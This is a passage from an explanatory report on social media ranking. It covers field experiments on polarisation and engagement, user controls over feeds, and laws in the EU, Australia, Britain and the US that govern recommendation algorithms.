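Affective polarisation fell by 0.027 standard deviations across all five rankers combined. A change of that size would move someone from the middle of the control group to about the 49th percentile. The average gap between people's thermometer ratings of the two parties shrank by 1.5 degrees, from about 40. Stray and colleagues compare this with two and a half years of the long-term rise in the United States, but the thermometer result alone is not significant at the 5% level.

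The effect on the index that combines the thermometer with a question about friendship is statistically significant (p ≈ 0.02). But the index was one of ten primary outcomes, and a strict correction for ten tests would require a p-value below 0.005. All five rankers' estimates point towards less polarisation, which gives the result some support, but less than five independent estimates would. The rankers were all compared with the same control group, so an unusual control group would shift all five estimates in the same direction.

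About half of the estimated fall came from people feeling cooler towards their own party and half from feeling warmer towards the other, though neither change is statistically significant on its own. This affects comparisons with the two-degree change that Piccardi and colleagues found, which was entirely in warmth towards the other party.

People also reported slightly worse experiences. The researchers asked whether users had recently learned something useful, made a meaningful connection, had a negative experience or seen content that was bad for the world. Their index of the answers fell by 0.038 standard deviations. Most of the fall came from two rankers, Add News and Challenging Stereotypes, which both added posts from accounts that people did not follow. *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, a post by the Prosocial Ranking Challenge team, suggests that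 more news about the other side may be depressing, and notes that the rankers had not gone through a proper cycle of user testing.

General trust in other people rose a little. There was no significant change in well-being, empathy for the other party, support for political violence, or beliefs about the other side's support for it. News knowledge did not change significantly either, even among people who received extra news.

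Only 3,739 participants answered the final survey, in January 2025. Completion rates were similar in every group, so the comparison is fair, but the results describe people who were willing to keep a research extension on their computer. The three rankers that added posts started about a month later than the other two, and later still on Facebook, so the final survey came after roughly three to four months of treatment, which is much longer than in most such experiments.

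### Did the challenge sacrifice engagement?

The paper's full title describes reducing polarisation "without Sacrificing Engagement". It reports that, overall, daily active time fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook (about 7% of average use) and 0.20 minutes on Reddit (about 11%), and rose by 0.32 minutes on X (about 11%).

The paper presents these figures as averages across all five rankers, but they are almost identical to its separate supplementary results for the two rankers based on bridging style. A simple average of the five rankers' results gives −0.29 minutes for Facebook, −0.12 for Reddit and only +0.13 for X. The headline gain on X therefore seems to be the result for those two rankers alone.

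Across all three platforms, the reported change is a loss of 0.19 minutes a day, or about 2%. It is not significant at the 5% level, but the confidence interval runs from a loss of nearly 5% to almost no change. The total number of likes, comments and other actions did not change significantly either.

The two rankers that significantly reduced polarisation best support the title, since total time hardly changed under either of them, though the data can't rule out a loss of about 4%. Both rankers also cut time on Facebook by about 7%, and Meta would earn nothing from extra time on X. Some of the rise on X may even have come from people leaving the changed Facebook, because the extension altered all the platforms at once.

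Results also depended on how much people used X. Among participants who had used it for no more than five minutes a week, total time on the three platforms fell significantly. Among those who had not used it at all, the reduction in polarisation was about half as large and no longer significant.

The title is therefore fair if it means that depolarising rankings do not always reduce total use, but it does not hold for Facebook. Diverse Approval is another exception because it reduced time on X by about a sixth without significantly reducing polarisation. The team says it does not know why the results differed so much between platforms.

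### Hiding toxic posts

An earlier experiment found a clearer drop in engagement. George Beknazar-Yuzbashev and three colleagues gave 742 users of Facebook, X and YouTube a browser extension that hid toxic posts and comments from a random group of them for six weeks in summer 2022. The extension used a fairly low threshold, hiding anything that a classifier predicted at least two in ten people would find rude, disrespectful or unreasonable. According to one of the researchers, writing in ProMarket, a University of Chicago publication, the group with hidden content spent about 9% less time on Facebook each day and saw and clicked on fewer advertisements. An index of engagement across the three platforms fell by 0.054 standard deviations.

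Some of the lost time went to other social media, such as Reddit. People who saw less toxicity also wrote less toxic posts. A company that removes toxic posts may therefore lose users' time to a competitor that leaves such posts up, although some of what those users post there may be more civil.

The platforms' own rankings did not adapt during the six-week treatment period. They kept selecting as much toxic content for the treated group as for the control group, even though the treated users could no longer see or respond to it.

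Engagement can fall without leaving users worse off, because people can want to see what an argument is about and still prefer not to have come across it. In a separate survey experiment with 4,120 people, more toxic posts made participants 18% more likely to open the comments. But when the researchers asked how much money participants would want for reading similar posts again, some toxic posts made the task less attractive.

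### Why the results differ

Some of these experiments removed a ranking and others replaced it. Switching to a chronological feed changes many things at once, and the changes depend on whom people follow and what the old ranking filtered out. The switch increased untrustworthy content on Facebook in 2020, while Milli and colleagues found that chronological timelines on Twitter in 2023 contained less anger than engagement-ranked ones. These effects may partly cancel out. The extension on X targeted posts that researchers already suspected of making people hostile, so it had a better chance of changing how people felt about the other party.

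Content is also much easier to change than attitudes. Piccardi and colleagues removed nine-tenths of the hostile posts that people would have seen, and warmth towards the other party rose by two degrees on a 100-degree scale. Feelings about a party build up over many years, through family, friends and other media as well as a feed. Views about recent events seem less fixed. Gauthier and colleagues found changes in opinions about the war in Ukraine and the investigations into Donald Trump, but none in affective polarisation. Their results on polarisation agree with the Meta studies, and the apparent conflict comes partly from measuring different things.

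Finally, browser extensions affect only desktop use. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, about half of the participants said they spent more than 90 minutes a day on social media, but the extension recorded an average of only about nine active minutes across the three platforms. Most of what they saw on their phones came from the ordinary rankings. The measured effects are therefore probably smaller than they would have been if the rankings had also changed on phones. This limitation cannot explain the null results at Meta, where the company changed the feeds itself.

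### From a few users to a whole platform

The team behind the challenge expects larger effects if a platform adopted one of its rankings for everyone. One reason is that people who see less hostile material may also post less of it. Suppose a new ranking directly removes 10% of the hostile posts that people see, and every reduction leads to a further reduction one-fifth as large because people write fewer such posts. The total is:

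10% × (1 + 0.2 + 0.2² + …) = 10% ÷ (1 − 0.2) = 12.5%

An experiment that changes a few thousand people's feeds misses most of the extra 2.5 points, because nearly everything the participants see still comes from people outside the experiment. The one-fifth figure is invented, and nobody has measured the real one on a working platform. The toxic-content experiment supports the assumption that exposure affects what people write, but the Bluesky experiment found no significant change in posting.

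Creators would also have a reason to adapt to a ranking that applied to their whole audience. Stray and colleagues hope that journalists and politicians would write more constructively. But these writers might instead learn which phrases a classifier scores as compassionate and add them to the same attacks. The experiments tested the classifiers only on writing by people who did not know it was being scored.

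A platform that adopted such a ranking would also retrain its model on all users' responses to it, which would affect later rankings. In the extension experiments, the platforms' models were still trained almost entirely on responses from people with ordinary feeds.

Users might react differently if they knew about the change. Most participants in the experiment with hostile posts did not notice it, but a company that announced such a policy for millions of people could expect accusations of political bias. Some users might leave, and others might look for the posts they thought the company was hiding.

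## Can users be given control of their own feeds?

A company that imposes one ranking on everyone has to defend it to users who dislike it. It can avoid part of that argument by letting users adjust their own feeds, and several large platforms now offer tools for this. The tools differ in how much of the ranking a user can change and how long the change lasts.

### What the current controls change

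On 13 October 2026 Facebook began letting people describe in writing what they want to see. Its tool, Your Algorithm, lists the interests that the system has inferred from a person's activity. Hutchinson (2026) reports in *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls* that users can add or remove topics or type a request to a chatbot. Someone who marks a post "Interested" or "Not interested" may also be asked what they liked or disliked. According to the company's announcement, which Sunil (2026) quotes in *Meta launches ‘Your Algorithm’ on Facebook, giving users more control over recommendations*, large language models interpret what people write, and the feed can change within the same session.

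These instructions adjust the ranking but do not replace it. Meta's *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system* lists a person's interests among the signals behind its predictions, along with their engagement with similar posts. *Meta publishes explainer on Your Algorithm controls* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that when a user adds an interest, the system gives that topic extra weight for a limited period. Meta described a similar limit for the "Interested" and "Not interested" buttons, which began as "Show more" and "Show less" in *New Ways to Customize Your Facebook Feed* (2022). Thurrott's *Facebook Gives Users More Control Over Their Newsfeed* quotes the company as saying that they would change a post's ranking score "temporarily".

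Instagram, which Meta also owns, gave its American users a similar panel for short videos in December 2025. They can add or remove categories of interest and see sample videos for each, according to RTTNews' *Instagram Rolls Out New "Your Algorithm" Controls For U.S. Reels Users*. Meta extended the controls to Instagram's main feed and Explore page in June 2026. Instagram also lets users clear their personalised recommendations so that the system starts learning again.

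On Threads, Meta's text-based network, users can ask for more or less of a topic by publishing a post that begins "Dear Algo". Since June 2026 they have also been able to make these requests privately. They choose whether a request lasts one, three or seven days, according to Ammon News' *Social media's next evolution*. TikTok has topic controls and keyword filters, but the company says the topic controls do not remove a subject entirely, as recommender researcher Christoph Trattner notes in *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?* (2026).

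Other controls let a user switch to a different feed. Meta's *User Control* lists a Facebook tab for friends' updates and custom Threads feeds that draw on chosen topics or people. Bluesky goes furthest by letting users subscribe to feeds that outsiders build and rank by their own rules.

### When clicks outweigh an instruction

Trattner gives the example of someone who spends two weeks reading about a serious illness because a friend is being tested for it. The results are reassuring and the reader loses interest, but the feed may keep showing material about the illness. The reader can now tell the platform to stop, but whether that works depends on how the system combines the instruction with the reader's behaviour.

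In an invented example, a user asks for fewer disaster videos, and the system subtracts a fixed penalty from their score:

score = interest predicted from behaviour − penalty for the user's request

| Situation | Disaster videos | Gardening videos | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the request | 0.30 | 0.25 | Disaster |
| Just after the request | 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20 | 0.25 | Gardening |
| After she watches reports of a flood near her home | 0.38 − 0.10 = 0.28 | 0.25 | Disaster |
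| If the penalty expires and she has watched nothing new | 0.30 | 0.25 | Disaster |

In the third row, the user's request is still in force, but a few evenings of worried viewing have outweighed it. She may reasonably conclude that the control does nothing.

Platforms also have far less data on users' instructions than on their behaviour, as Meta (2022) described in an engineering post about "Show more" and "Show less". This shortage matters less than it used to, because language models can learn a lot from a short text. Cruz, Bjerre-Nielsen and colleagues, in *A Description is Worth a Million Clicks*, gave a language model people's past reviews of books and products and asked it to predict their later choices. With no training on the task, it did about as well as a conventional recommender trained on around a million interactions. They attribute this to the fact that a review describes qualities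 many items share, while a click records only one choice.

People write reviews after they have read a book, not as instructions to a recommender. The study also judged success by what people went on to choose, so it can't show whether a system should follow a person's words or their choices when the two conflict. Still, combining reviews with interactions worked better than using either alone, which suggests that a platform could learn a lot from what users write.

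To make a user's request last, a platform could use a filter instead of a penalty. The filter would remove the topic from the pool regardless of its score, so later clicks could not bring it back. But the filter needs a classifier to recognise the topic. If 50 disaster videos a week reach the filter and the classifier recognises 90% of them, five will still get through. The filter may also remove a flood warning that the user would have wanted.

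A reset doesn't solve the problem either if the user's habits conflict with her wishes. Suppose she finishes 40% of the disaster videos she sees and 25% of the gardening videos. A reset erases the system's estimates of both figures, but after the system has shown her 100 videos of each kind, its new estimates will typically be within about five percentage points of the truth, and it will very probably rank disaster videos first again. A reset would work better for Trattner's reader, because he has stopped watching videos about the illness and will not retrain the system to show them. Resets therefore suit people whose behaviour has already changed, although they also discard whatever the system had learned correctly.

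Even a choice between whole feeds may not last. *It's not you, Juan, it's us*, published in Tech Policy Press, reports that Facebook switched the writer's feed from "Most Recent" back to "Top Stories" dozens of times against her wishes. This is one person's account of an older version of Facebook, but a setting that users must keep restoring gives them little control.

### Training a profile and correcting it

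Trattner distinguishes between training a profile through behaviour and correcting it deliberately. Every click trains the profile, and the system has to infer what the click means. A correction, such as "I no longer want recommendations about this", should have a defined effect for a defined time. If the system treats it as one more signal, the user can't know when it will stop having an effect.

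He thinks a request to "show less" of something can remain adaptive as long as its meaning is clear, but a pause or a removal should last for its stated period unless the user deliberately changes it. Reading one related article should not end the pause or removal. He also wants corrections to be narrow, so that pausing recommended disaster videos does not hide a local newspaper the user follows or remove its reports from search. And he wants the platform to explain what will replace the missing content, since the replacement feed also follows rules that somebody chose.

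His test of such a control is whether an excluded topic returns before the agreed time. An auditor could run it with automated accounts, as researchers have done on YouTube. Two groups of accounts would build up the same viewing history, and one group would then exclude a topic for 30 days. Both groups would search for and watch a few related videos. The control would have failed if, before day 30, the topic's share of recommendations in the group that excluded it climbed back towards its share in the other group. The second group is needed because a topic can also fade by itself, for instance when a news story ends. An occasional stray video would point to an imperfect classifier, while a steady rise after the searches would suggest that the recommender was following viewing behaviour over the instruction.

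It may make sense for users' instructions to expire, because tastes change and a system that never shows a topic collects no evidence that a user has become interested in it again. A user who excluded football during a bad season might be glad to see it two years later. When the exclusion expires, the platform could ask her whether to renew it, which would respect her original request better than inferring a change of mind from one click.

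Passing Trattner's test would show that a control works as described but, as he points out, not that it reduces polarisation or improves anyone's mental health.

### Feeds ranked by chosen values

Most controls deal in topics, but a user may care more about the character of posts than their subject. Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2026), in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, let people rank their feeds by the 19 basic values in Schwartz's scheme, which include caring, achievement and tradition. A language model first estimates how strongly each post expresses each value. The user's priorities then supply the weights:

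score of a post = Σ (user's weight for a value × how strongly the post expresses it)

This has the same form as an engagement formula, but the user sets the weights, and the terms describe the post instead of predicting what the user will do. Later clicks therefore can't outweigh the user's choice.

The researchers ran two experiments, with 141 and 250 participants, using people's own feeds from X. In the first, a questionnaire about values determined the weights. In the second, participants adjusted the weights themselves and watched the feed change. Each person then saw two unlabelled feeds, one ranked by values and the original ranked by engagement, and had to identify which was which. Participants could tell them apart, though less well when they had adjusted many values at once. The decline levelled off as the combinations became more complicated.

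Some decline is to be expected. A person who raises only caring will see an obvious difference, while someone who raises caring, achievement and tradition together gets a mixture of posts that rank high for different reasons. Schwartz's theory also holds that some values conflict, so a user can ask for a combination that few posts offer.

The new rankings differed greatly from the old ones. Across 188 feeds, the average Kendall's tau was 0.06. This statistic compares two rankings by looking at every pair of posts:

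tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) ÷ all pairs

A tau of 0.06 means that about 53% of pairs kept their order and 47% swapped. Shuffling the posts at random would give a tau of about 0, so the figure shows how far the feeds moved from the engagement ranking, but not that users would like the change. The recognition test is better evidence that the controls work as intended, though it doesn't show that people would want to use the feeds every day.

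### Feeds built from an interview

Users may struggle to say what they want from a feed. *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (Popowski, Wu and colleagues, 2026) calls this the articulation gap. Someone who asks for light-hearted humour may not have considered how much sarcasm to allow, and someone who asks for news may not have decided whether opinion pieces count. Users notice what they left out only when the feed shows them posts they don't want.

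Their remedy is to have a language model interview the user, who may start with only a vague idea of what they want. The model asks what the feed is for, then which topics belong in it, and finally which qualities make a post welcome or unwelcome, suggesting examples and difficult cases. The interview produces a written description of the feed, which another language model uses to select and rank posts from Bluesky.

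In an experiment, 400 people each wrote a description of the feed they wanted. The researchers then randomly assigned them either to the interview or to revise the description alone with similar guidance. Of those who had the interview, 48% preferred the resulting feed to the one from their first description, 29% preferred the first one, and 23% were neutral. In the other group, preferences split almost evenly between the old and new feeds. This suggests that the interview questions themselves helped, not just the chance to revise.

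Participants also rated more posts in the interview-based feeds as desirable and fewer as undesirable, and they did not find the process significantly more burdensome. The benefit was greatest for people whose first descriptions had left out their more unusual preferences. But slightly more than half of the people interviewed did not prefer the interview-based feed. They were also comparing it with a feed they had described themselves minutes earlier, so the result can't show whether people would choose an interview-based feed over an engagement-ranked one, or still like it after a month.

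An interview can bring out a preference that someone already has, but it doesn't supply the knowledge needed to act on it. For example, some of Kim and colleagues' participants did not know which news outlets were trustworthy.

### Leaving the ranking to someone else

Few people will want to design a feed, but many might choose one from a menu. The news site The Markup published one parent's account of pressing "Don't recommend channel" on objectionable videos in her son's YouTube feed. She would have preferred a drop-down list of recommenders, with options such as "hate-free" or videos chosen by a favourite chess channel. Middleware would provide such a list. This is software from independent companies that sits between a platform and its users and ranks posts for the users.

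Bluesky is the main working example of user-controlled feeds. Tools such as Graze and Skyfeed let people build feeds there without writing the whole system themselves. Popowski and colleagues report that users can choose from tens of thousands of custom feeds, some of which have tens of thousands of users. A feed with 40,000 users would reach about 0.1% of Bluesky's 40 million users.

On most other platforms, the first obstacle is access to data. A ranker needs candidate posts, which usually only the platform has. A browser extension can reorder the posts a platform sends, but it can't easily find better ones. A company that depended on extensions would also miss whatever its customers see in phone apps, as the Prosocial Ranking Challenge did.

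Better access creates a privacy problem. The ranker may need years of data on a person's behaviour to predict what they will value. It also needs access to posts by the person's friends, who may have shared those posts with only 50 people and never agreed to send them to another company. Bluesky largely avoids this problem because its posts are public. Elsewhere, a ranker could run on the user's device, with less computing power than the platform has, or use only public posts, with less information.

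The amount of computation depends heavily on the design. Suppose a service has 100,000 users and considers 500 candidate posts a day for each of them. If a language model compares every candidate with the user's own written description, it makes 50 million judgements a day. If the candidates instead come from a shared pool of a million posts, and the model labels each post once for the values it expresses, the service needs only a million labels. It can then rank the posts for each user by simple arithmetic with that user's weights. Value-based ranking is therefore much easier to run for many people than ranking by individual written descriptions, although Popowski and colleagues suggest that a smaller model could eventually replace the large one in their system.

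A rival ranker might also optimize for engagement. Graze's own Trending News feed, for example, has ranked posts by their interactions. An independent company that sells advertising would have the same reason as a platform to keep people scrolling, and one that charges a subscription would still need its customers to return. Even if no company intends to maximize engagement, competition can favor the rankers that attract the most use if users try several and keep whichever they open most often.

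Middleware's one real advantage here is that choosing a ranker is a separate decision that people can make calmly, whereas a feed that learns from clicks learns mostly from impulsive behavior. This helps only if people can compare rankers on something other than how absorbing they are, and if their choice stays in place.

### Most people keep the default

The usual objection to all of these tools is that few people change their settings, but some evidence suggests otherwise. About a quarter of the X users in Gauthier and colleagues' experiment had already chosen the chronological feed, and many of Cen and colleagues' participants said they tried to steer their recommendations. However, the X users had volunteered for a study, and switching to a Following feed takes one tap. Fewer people are likely to use a topic panel several menus deep.

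Even an excellent control achieves little if few people use it. If 5% of users turn on a setting that removes 60% of the hostile posts from their feeds, the total number that people see falls by 3% (0.05 × 0.6), assuming that these users previously saw a typical amount. A change to the default that removed 10% for everyone would do more than three times as much. The gap is probably wider in practice, because people who enjoy hostile posts have little reason to turn the setting on, even when other people bear the harm. Trattner accepts that better controls can't replace safe defaults for people who never open the settings.

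Conversational controls address part of the objection. Typing "keep my local newspaper, but fewer disaster videos" is easier than finding the right combination of switches, and Facebook has put its new tools in the menu on every post. Allcott and colleagues' experiment with time limits also suggests that people will restrict themselves when given a convenient tool. But short expiry times can cancel the saving in effort. A Threads user who wants less stressful news has to make the request about 52 times a year, even if she always picks the longest option.

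A platform could also require every new user to pick one of two or three feeds before continuing, with none selected in advance. This goes further than European law, which requires the largest platforms to offer a feed that does not rely on profiling but lets them keep another as the default. A forced choice would reach people who never open the settings, though many would tap the first option to get to the app. New users also know least about what each feed will be like after a month, so it would be better to ask again once they have tried more than one. The platform would still control which feeds it offered and how it described them.

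## What do laws require of recommendation feeds?

A platform that lets users choose between feeds can also hide, limit or withdraw that choice. Several governments now restrict some of these decisions by law. Most of their laws require a company to explain its ranking or offer an alternative, but still allow it to maximise engagement in its main feed. Only a few affect the ranking objective.

| What the law takes from the platform | Example | Effect on the objective |
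|---|---|---|
| Secrecy about ranking | EU Digital Services Act, Article 27 | None |
| The option of offering only a personalised feed | Digital Services Act, Article 38 | None in the main feed |
| The choice of default feed | Australia's "My Feed, My Way" | None in the recommended feed, though fewer people may use it |
| The freedom to leave known risks alone | Digital Services Act, Articles 34 and 35; Australia's duty of care | Indirect, since reducing a risk may mean changing the ranking |
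| Access to some users | Australia's minimum age of 16 | None for everyone else |
| The choice of what to promote | China's 2022 rules | Direct |

### Explanations and alternative feeds

Article 27 of the Digital Services Act, which the European Union passed in 2022, requires platforms to describe the main parameters of their recommenders in their terms and conditions and to give reasons for their relative importance. It does not require them to publish the weights, so a company can say that predicted replies matter a great deal without revealing whether a reply counts as much as five likes or fifty. Trattner notes that if a platform offers several ways to order a feed, it must also give users direct access to the setting.

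Article 38 covers only the largest services, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. They must offer at least one version of each recommender that does not rely on profiling, but the article does not specify what should replace the personal selection. TikTok announced in 2023 that its European feeds without personalisation would show videos popular locally and around the world, according to The Rundown AI's *Australia wants users to choose whether their default feed is personalized*. Such a feed doesn't build on the viewer's own habits, but it still depends on other people's engagement, so a video with a lucky start can benefit, as songs did in the MusicLab experiment.

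An alternative feed is also of little use if the app keeps switching back. In October 2025, in a case that the digital rights group Bits of Freedom had brought against Meta, an Amsterdam court ordered the company to let Dutch users of Facebook and Instagram choose a feed without profiling, and to keep that choice in place when they reopened the app.

### Australia's choice of default

Australia's plans have included a lasting choice of feeds from the start. Parliament passed the Digital Duty of Care law on 25 November 2026 (McGuirk, *Australia passes online safety law*, 2026). The part that concerns feeds is called "My Feed, My Way". According to the Prime Minister of Australia's *My feed, My Way* (2026), which announced the plan in September, social media platforms will have to notify new and existing users and offer them two default feeds, one that includes personal recommendations and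 one that shows the friends and creators they have chosen to follow. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, promised people over 16 a "genuine and enduring choice", as quoted in Michigan Public's *Australian social media users to be offered choice to opt out* (2026).

Many apps already have a Following tab but return users to recommendations on the next visit. GeekRadar's *Australia's online safety vote puts the default social feed in users' hands* (2026) suggests testing the new law by checking whether someone who picks the following feed on Friday still sees it on Saturday.

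No app has to change yet. The broader duty takes effect after a 12-month transition, and the requirement to offer a feed choice depends on rules that the communications minister, Anika Wells, can now make. Those rules will specify which services must offer the choice and how the controls must work.

The government's description specifies whose posts appear in a following feed but, as GeekRadar points out, not their order, so a platform might still rank followed accounts by predicted engagement. Choosing the feed also doesn't in itself limit what data the app collects, so people who opt out of recommendations could still supply training data for the recommender that everyone else uses. Their following feeds will also contain accounts that the recommender once led them to follow, which is how the algorithm's influence persisted in Gauthier and colleagues' experiment on X.

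It is less clear what happens to users who dismiss the notification. The Australian campaign Fix Our Feeds had asked for recommendations to be opt-in. Rintoul's *Social media laws* reports that Wells said they would not be, and that users would get a pop-up box with a clear choice. The campaign nevertheless considers the law consistent with its approach, according to Channel 4 News' *Should social media algorithms be opt-in?* (2026). Both positions make sense if users have to choose before they can continue. If users can close the box without choosing, the default feed matters more than the box does. Suppose 10% of users choose the following feed, 20% choose recommendations and 70% close the box. If recommendations are the default, 10% of users end up on the following feed. If the following feed is the default, 80% do.

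The minister will also need a workable definition. Under the Australian Government's draft *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026), published in September, a service has a "recommender feature" if it can select and display material by reference to any information associated with a user's account. That information includes the list of accounts a user follows. Read literally, the definition therefore covers the following feed too, so it can't by itself separate the two options.

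Under the draft, failing to provide a required tool breaches the duty of care as a whole. The maximum penalty in the final law is A$109.2 million or 5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. The percentage is the greater amount when turnover exceeds A$2.184 billion. For a company with a turnover of A$200 billion, the maximum would be A$10 billion, though a court would decide the actual amount.

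Angus Taylor, the opposition leader, has promised to repeal the law if his party wins the 2028 election. Both the opposition and the United States have warned that it will lead to censorship of lawful speech. The Liberal Party of Australia's *Coalition opposes Labor’s digital duty of care bill it’s current form* objected to the draft's weak safeguards for journalism and to the power it gave the minister. These criticisms apply more to the rules on harmful material than to the choice of feed, which lets users keep the feed they have.

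### Instagram's objection

In September Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, warned Australian journalists that people who switch to a chronological feed have a worse experience. He said engagement can fall by as much as 50%, satisfaction scores drop sharply, and companies, brands and publishers come to dominate the feed. Constantin (2026), in *Instagram’s head says engagement falls by half without the algorithm*, replies that the law's supporters are hoping for lower engagement. Wells had made that case herself, saying that platforms "have been optimized for engagement and for attachment, not for well-being" (Hutchinson, 2026, *Australia’s proposed algorithmic opt-out gets pushback*).

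The reply is fair, but a drop in use isn't automatically good for anyone. Mosseri's 50% would include both people who leave early because they have seen all their friends' news and people who leave because they couldn't find it.

The claim about satisfaction is more serious, because if it is right, many people will regret opting out. To judge it, outsiders would need published data on what Instagram asked, how many people answered, and whether it had assigned them to the chronological feed at random. Random assignment is normally a strength, but here it would measure the effect on people who mostly didn't want that feed, while the Australian scheme gives it to those who ask for it. The independent evidence doesn't suggest such a steep drop in satisfaction. The Twitter users in Milli and colleagues' study were almost indifferent between the two kinds of timeline, although Twitter in 2023 was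 a very different product from Instagram.

Mosseri's point about brands is the easiest to check. If someone follows 90 friends who each post once a week and 10 businesses that each post five times a day, the friends produce about 13 posts a day and the businesses 50. Businesses then fill nearly 80% of a purely chronological feed. Constantin accepts that this is a real problem but blames Instagram, arguing that its ranked feed led professional accounts to post in volume. That may be partly true, but a chronological feed gives businesses at least as much reason to post often, since every new post goes straight to the top.

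A platform could solve much of this without going back to ranking posts by engagement. Capping the feed at one post per account each day would reduce the businesses' share to about 44%. The Australian rules could allow or even require such a cap, because the government has promised a feed of followed accounts, not a strictly chronological one.

Some supporters also expect too much of the plan. In Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION* (2026), Brooke Nickel, a public health researcher at the University of Sydney, welcomed it as a way to protect people from repeated exposure to misleading health claims. It could protect them from claims that arrive through recommendations, but not from those made by influencers they follow. In 2020, Facebook's chronological feed contained more material from untrustworthy sources than its ranked feed.

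### Duties to reduce risk

Laws that require companies to manage risk come closer to regulating the objective. Article 34 of the Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess the systemic risks of their services at least once a year, including risks that arise from the design of their recommenders. These risks include the spread of illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections, public health and children. Under Article 35, platforms must take reasonable measures against the risks they find, which can include adapting the recommender. Neither article specifies what a recommender should maximise, but if a company finds that the weight it gives to replies promotes threats against politicians, it must act, and cutting that weight may be the obvious remedy. The European Commission can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide turnover for failing to comply.

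Enforcement against ranking has been slow. In February 2026, the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's addictive design broke the Act, citing endless scrolling, autoplay, notifications and a highly personalised recommender. It suggested that TikTok would have to change the basic design of its service. TikTok can contest the finding, so it does not settle what the law requires. The first fine under the Act, €120 million against X in December 2025, concerned misleading account badges, a poor archive of advertisements and researchers' access to data. The Commission is investigating X's recommender separately, and in January 2026 it extended that investigation to cover X's move to a system based on its Grok language model.

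The Commission's 2025 guidelines on protecting minors are more specific than the Act. They advise platforms to prioritise what young users say they want over what the platform infers from their engagement, which is a clear example of objective correction. They also recommend complete and permanent feed resets and, as Trattner reports, feedback tools with swift, direct and lasting effects. Companies don't have to follow the guidelines, but the Commission uses them to judge whether a platform has met its duties to children. The EU may eventually go further with the Digital Fairness Act, a consumer law that could address unfair personalisation. The Commission was still preparing it in November 2026.

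Australia's duty of care follows a similar model but covers many more services. *A Digital Duty of Care for Australia* (Australian Government, 2026), a policy paper from May, described a framework for providers of online services to Australians. The law applies to games, apps and chatbots as well as social media. *Parliament passes Digital Duty of Care legislation* (So, 2026) reports that the law excludes low-risk small businesses, such as a café with a website.

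The September draft required each provider to ensure a safe online environment "so far as is reasonably practicable". Deciding what was practicable meant weighing the likelihood and severity of a harm against the cost of preventing it, and considering what the provider knew or ought to have known. This would make a company's internal experiments important evidence. A company with a result like Facebook's 2019 finding about angry reactions would know of a risk and an inexpensive way to reduce it, so it would find inaction hard to defend. The same rule could discourage companies from running such experiments, though a regulator could argue that they ought to have known about the risk anyway.

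Under the draft, companies also had to assess risks in writing every year and before any change that could add new ones. X has changed its ranking weights several times since August 2026. Under that wording, any of those changes that might have made the feed more harmful could have needed an assessment. *Australia passes tough legislation requiring big tech to preempt foreseeable harms* (Smalley, 2026) describes the final law as covering major design changes such as endless scrolling, so routine adjustments to weights may not be covered.

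Services must also protect users under 18 from design features with "negative behavioural impacts". The draft declared that recommenders have such impacts, as do endless feeds, public counts of likes, and posts that disappear after a time. The regulator therefore doesn't have to prove harm in each case. But this approach treats all recommenders alike, although a model that ranks by survey answers may affect a teenager quite differently from one that ranks by watch time.

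Australia's draft duty is narrower than the European one in one respect. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026) argued that the draft defined safety as protection from harmful content and conduct, so it would be unlikely to cover risks to democracy, elections or media freedom. Most of the field experiments on ranking measured political attitudes or hostility between parties, so a platform could include their results in a European risk assessment and leave them out of an Australian one.

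To get the law through the Senate, the government agreed to the Greens' demand that people who are harmed be able to sue. Information Age's *Digital Duty of Care could cost Big Tech billions* (2026) predicts many lawsuits. Judges may then have to decide whether a particular ranking was reasonable, which companies have so far mostly decided for themselves.

Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 also imposes duties on services, and its rules on ranking go further for children than for adults. Since July 2025 the regulator, Ofcom, has expected services with risky recommenders to keep pornography and material that encourages suicide, self-harm or eating disorders out of children's feeds, and to give less prominence to some other material, such as violent content. Platforms already use both filtering and demotion on their own initiative. The campaign behind Fix Our Feeds now wants Britain to make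 recommendations opt-in for everyone. It commissioned a survey of 1,966 adults, in which 90% said they were worried about algorithms recommending content that harms children's mental health. The survey is good evidence of concern, but people can share that concern and still want their own recommendations. Responding to Channel 4 News, the government pointed to the ban on social media for under-16s that it is introducing.

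### Keeping young people away from recommenders

Australia's social media ban for under-16s took effect in December 2025. The Australian Government's *Updates to social media minimum age rules* defines the platforms it covers partly by whether they have recommenders that use account information, or features such as endless feeds and disappearing posts. The ban removes under-16s from the feedback loop, both as viewers and as a source of training data. Once users turn 16, they get the same ranking as adults. The ban also does nothing for children who get past the age check and whom the platform then treats as older.

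In Ireland, the *Online Safety (Recommender Algorithms) Bill 2025* (2026), proposed by the small left-wing party People Before Profit, would let young people keep using video platforms but ban recommendation algorithms for anyone under 18 or of unknown age. Adults would get recommendations based on profiling only if they opted in. The rule for unknown ages would give adults a reason to prove theirs, so the bill would also encourage identity checks.

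American states have taken a similar route but leave the decision to parents. California's SB 976, passed in 2024, bars platforms from giving minors an "addictive feed" without a parent's consent. It defines this as a feed that selects posts using information about the user or the user's device, with exceptions such as posts by authors the user has asked to see. At first the law applied only if a platform knew that a user was a minor. The statute requires platforms to work out users' ages from 1 January 2027. New York passed its own version, the SAFE for Kids Act, the same year as California. Its attorney general proposed detailed rules in September 2025, and the restrictions begin 180 days after the rules are final.

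Neither state regulates what a feed maximises. A feed would need a parent's consent whether it ranked posts by a teenager's clicks or by their survey answers, because both are information about the user. A feed of the most popular posts nationally might not need consent.

### Is a ranking a form of speech?

American laws on feeds must also comply with the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to regulate speech. In 2021 Florida and Texas passed laws that restricted how large platforms could remove or demote posts. NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Meta and Google, challenged both. The Supreme Court decided the cases together in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) and sent them back to the lower courts because those courts had not considered everything the laws covered.

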